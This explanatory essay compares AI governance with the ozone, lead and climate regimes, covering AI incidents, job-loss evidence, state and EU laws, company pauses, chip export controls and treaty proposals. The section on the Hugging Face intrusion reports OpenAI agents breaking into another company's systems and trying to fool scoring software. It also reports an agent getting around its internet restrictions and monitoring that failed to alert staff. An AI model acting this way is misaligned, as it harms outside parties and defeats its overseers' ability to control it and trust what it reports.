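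Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to give up its main product. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. The article also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The two companies' position is closer to DuPont's in 1986, when it accepted a worldwide limit on CFCs but opposed a phaseout, than to DuPont's in 1988, when it promised to stop making them.

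## AI: traceable incidents, disputed harms and who moves first

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs days after scientists reported that ozone had thinned over populated areas. The evidence on AI's harms is more uneven. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into another company's computers. But economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced employment among young people.

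### Who traced the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

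OpenAI did not initially know who was responsible either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data, and three days later found evidence that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

| Who investigated | What they established | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An AI system had broken in and taken about 17,600 actions | 16 and 29 July |
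| OpenAI | The agents were its own, and its monitoring had failed to alert staff | 21 July and 26 August |
| METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations | About 700 of the 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages joined the attack | 26 August |

Identifying the agents was easier than explaining their behavior. OpenAI first thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a test they were taking. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scoring software.

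OpenAI requested the outside review and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air, without asking the companies that made it, but the best records of what an AI agent did usually belong to its developer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the claims and that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

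METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, read the full records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In May it had already documented 44 cases at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

AI therefore meets the attribution condition for incidents like this one, provided the developer cooperates. If someone had run an open-weight model on rented computers, there might have been no developer records to search. The incident does not prove that a future system could permanently escape human control, which is still a prediction, as ozone depletion was in 1974.

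Governments can act on a prediction, but researchers disagree about who should have to prove what. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe two positions. Righetti proposes tests that would convince officials a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe, so missing evidence would hold up the developer rather than the regulator. But the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

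### Whether AI has cost young people jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study American records from ADP, a large payroll company. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare how employment has changed in the most and least exposed occupations since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They adjust for anything that affects a whole firm, such as falling sales. In their August 2026 update, they report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19 percent below that of their peers, but they find no widespread displacement.

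A 19 percent gap in employment between the most and least exposed jobs can be larger than the share of jobs lost. If employment in the least exposed jobs grew from 100 to 110 while employment in the most exposed fell from 100 to 89, the gap would be 19 percent, but only 11 percent of the most exposed jobs would have disappeared.

Wu looks at graduate unemployment instead and finds no spike. Both results can be right, because the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is not counted. The rate also covers graduates in every field, which can hide losses in a few occupations.

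Lambert and Schindler put more weight on remote work. Its effects are hard to separate from those of AI because AI is best at work done on a computer, which people can often do from home. Remote work could reduce hiring of beginners if they are harder to train at a distance, or if employers find they can hire someone abroad instead. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported in 2025 that the gap they found remained when they left out jobs suited to remote work. This is evidence against remote work being the whole explanation, but remote work could still account for part of the gap.

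Researchers cannot yet reliably attribute job losses to AI. They could link lead in blood to gasoline because blood lead levels rose and fell with the previous month's gasoline sales. Studies of AI and employment mostly measure exposure by what AI could do in each occupation, which is weaker evidence than a record of how much each employer uses it.

### Who gains and who is harmed

| Harm | Who gains from the AI | Who could be harmed | What voters might notice first |
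|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Developers and ordinary users | Anyone the misuser attacks, possibly in another country | Fraud and cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Developers and their customers | Potentially everyone, including the developers | Incidents during testing, if companies disclose them |
| Economic displacement | Employers, their customers and developers | Workers whose jobs AI can do | Fewer job openings, which could have several causes |

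Loss of control is unusual because the people running AI companies would be among the victims. That gives them a personal reason for caution, but a developer gains little safety by holding back if it expects a rival to take the same risk.

Governments could still reduce the damage from lead poisoning and acid rain after decades of harm. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might be unable to stop it by the time the harm was obvious, so governments would have to respond to smaller incidents first. The Hugging Face intrusion led to California's lawsuit and to a Senate investigation, which Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September. By early December, the intrusion had not led to a federal law on AI safety.

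Voters care about AI, but the November 2026 elections gave clearer evidence of concern about the local effects of data centers than about loss of control of AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll question combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike because they use so much electricity and water. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers.

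AI partly meets the proximity condition. Some of its harms are close enough to people that opposing them wins votes. But a town that blocks a data center mainly protects itself from noise and higher electricity bills, and the developer can build elsewhere.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI and can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules are stricter for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also adopted binding rules.

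Like the bans on CFC sprays, these laws apply to both local companies and foreign ones that sell in the market. Once a developer has written a safety plan for California, it can reuse much of it in New York. But the California and New York laws mostly require companies to plan and report, whereas the spray bans removed the harmful product.

Early laws can also be reversed. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the new version drops many of the original safety and testing requirements.

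Congress may now protect the laws of states that moved first. A House bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding their own rules for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill.

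Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argues that states can test rules for Congress to copy. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Matt Schruers, the leader of an industry trade group, who replies that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Both can be right, since testing is useful only if states try different rules, and those differences raise companies' costs.

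### Whether a company that pauses helps its rivals

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI paused more of its work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

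These companies paused because of their own problems, so the pauses resemble product recalls more than the early bans on CFC sprays. A company that cannot control its own agents has reason to stop even if its rivals continue. The pauses show that a developer can survive stopping training for weeks, but not that it could survive stopping for a year.

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That is good evidence that Anthropic expected pausing to give its rivals an advantage. The six-week training delay it announced in November was a much smaller commitment than the earlier pledge.

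A delay by itself only gives rivals time to catch up, but a company can still lower their costs by publishing what it learns. OpenAI said it released its account of the Hugging Face incident partly to help other developers contain and monitor their systems. Better monitoring could help AI governance much as cheaper solar panels helped climate policy, since any developer can adopt a published method.

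On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Common rules like these could reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Among the early movers in AI, only governments have so far set rules that also bind their companies' competitors.

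### Chip controls and Montreal's trade restrictions

American export restrictions on advanced chips are the closest existing counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with countries outside the treaty.

Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centers in other countries. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers of covered chips need a license if they know the data center receiving them will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses because of the risk that chips will be diverted.

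The limit on rented computing is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶.

The Commerce Department also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This is closer to the Montreal Protocol's methods because it threatens a third country's wider trade. But the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, and had asked Congress for a law on the subject.

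The American chip rule differs from the Montreal Protocol mainly in that China cannot regain access to the chips by limiting its own AI. Suppose such limits would cost a country $5 billion a year and American chips are worth $8 billion a year to it. Accepting the limits would leave it $3 billion better off if doing so let it buy the chips, but $5 billion worse off if it could not buy them either way. The American rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it creates no incentive to accept limits.

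That incentive would also weaken as China's own chips improved. If they reduced the value of American chips to $4 billion, access would no longer offset the cost of the limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

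### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they planned to exchange methods for testing models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, and that two Chinese ministries opposed the new chip rule.

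The dialogue sets no limits, but it could still lead to them. The 1985 Vienna meeting on ozone set none either, and a binding treaty followed two years later. But by then the United States wanted a treaty that restricted its own producers. Now Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards.

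### Proposals for an AI treaty

Researchers have proposed stricter controls than governments have. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers would need approval for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and the developers' security, and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable.

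Even supporters of such treaties disagree about where to set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. In 1987 governments could argue about a 20 or 50 percent cut in CFCs because they already knew how much each country produced.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes how a limit would end under a hypothetical agreement between China and the NATO countries. It recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organization would decide what has to happen before the limit can rise. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center is about four months, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

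Montreal's limits grew stricter as companies developed substitutes, whereas the limit under this proposal would loosen as safety research progressed. That gives developers a reason both to fund the research and to exaggerate its results. The proposal also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that members could not shut down one another's AI development, so they would comply mainly out of concern for their reputation. Kyoto relied on much the same pressure, and Canada left without a penalty.

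AI does not currently meet the condition that a treaty penalize countries for staying out. The United States can impose a penalty as long as its allies control the best chips, but there is no treaty for China to join.
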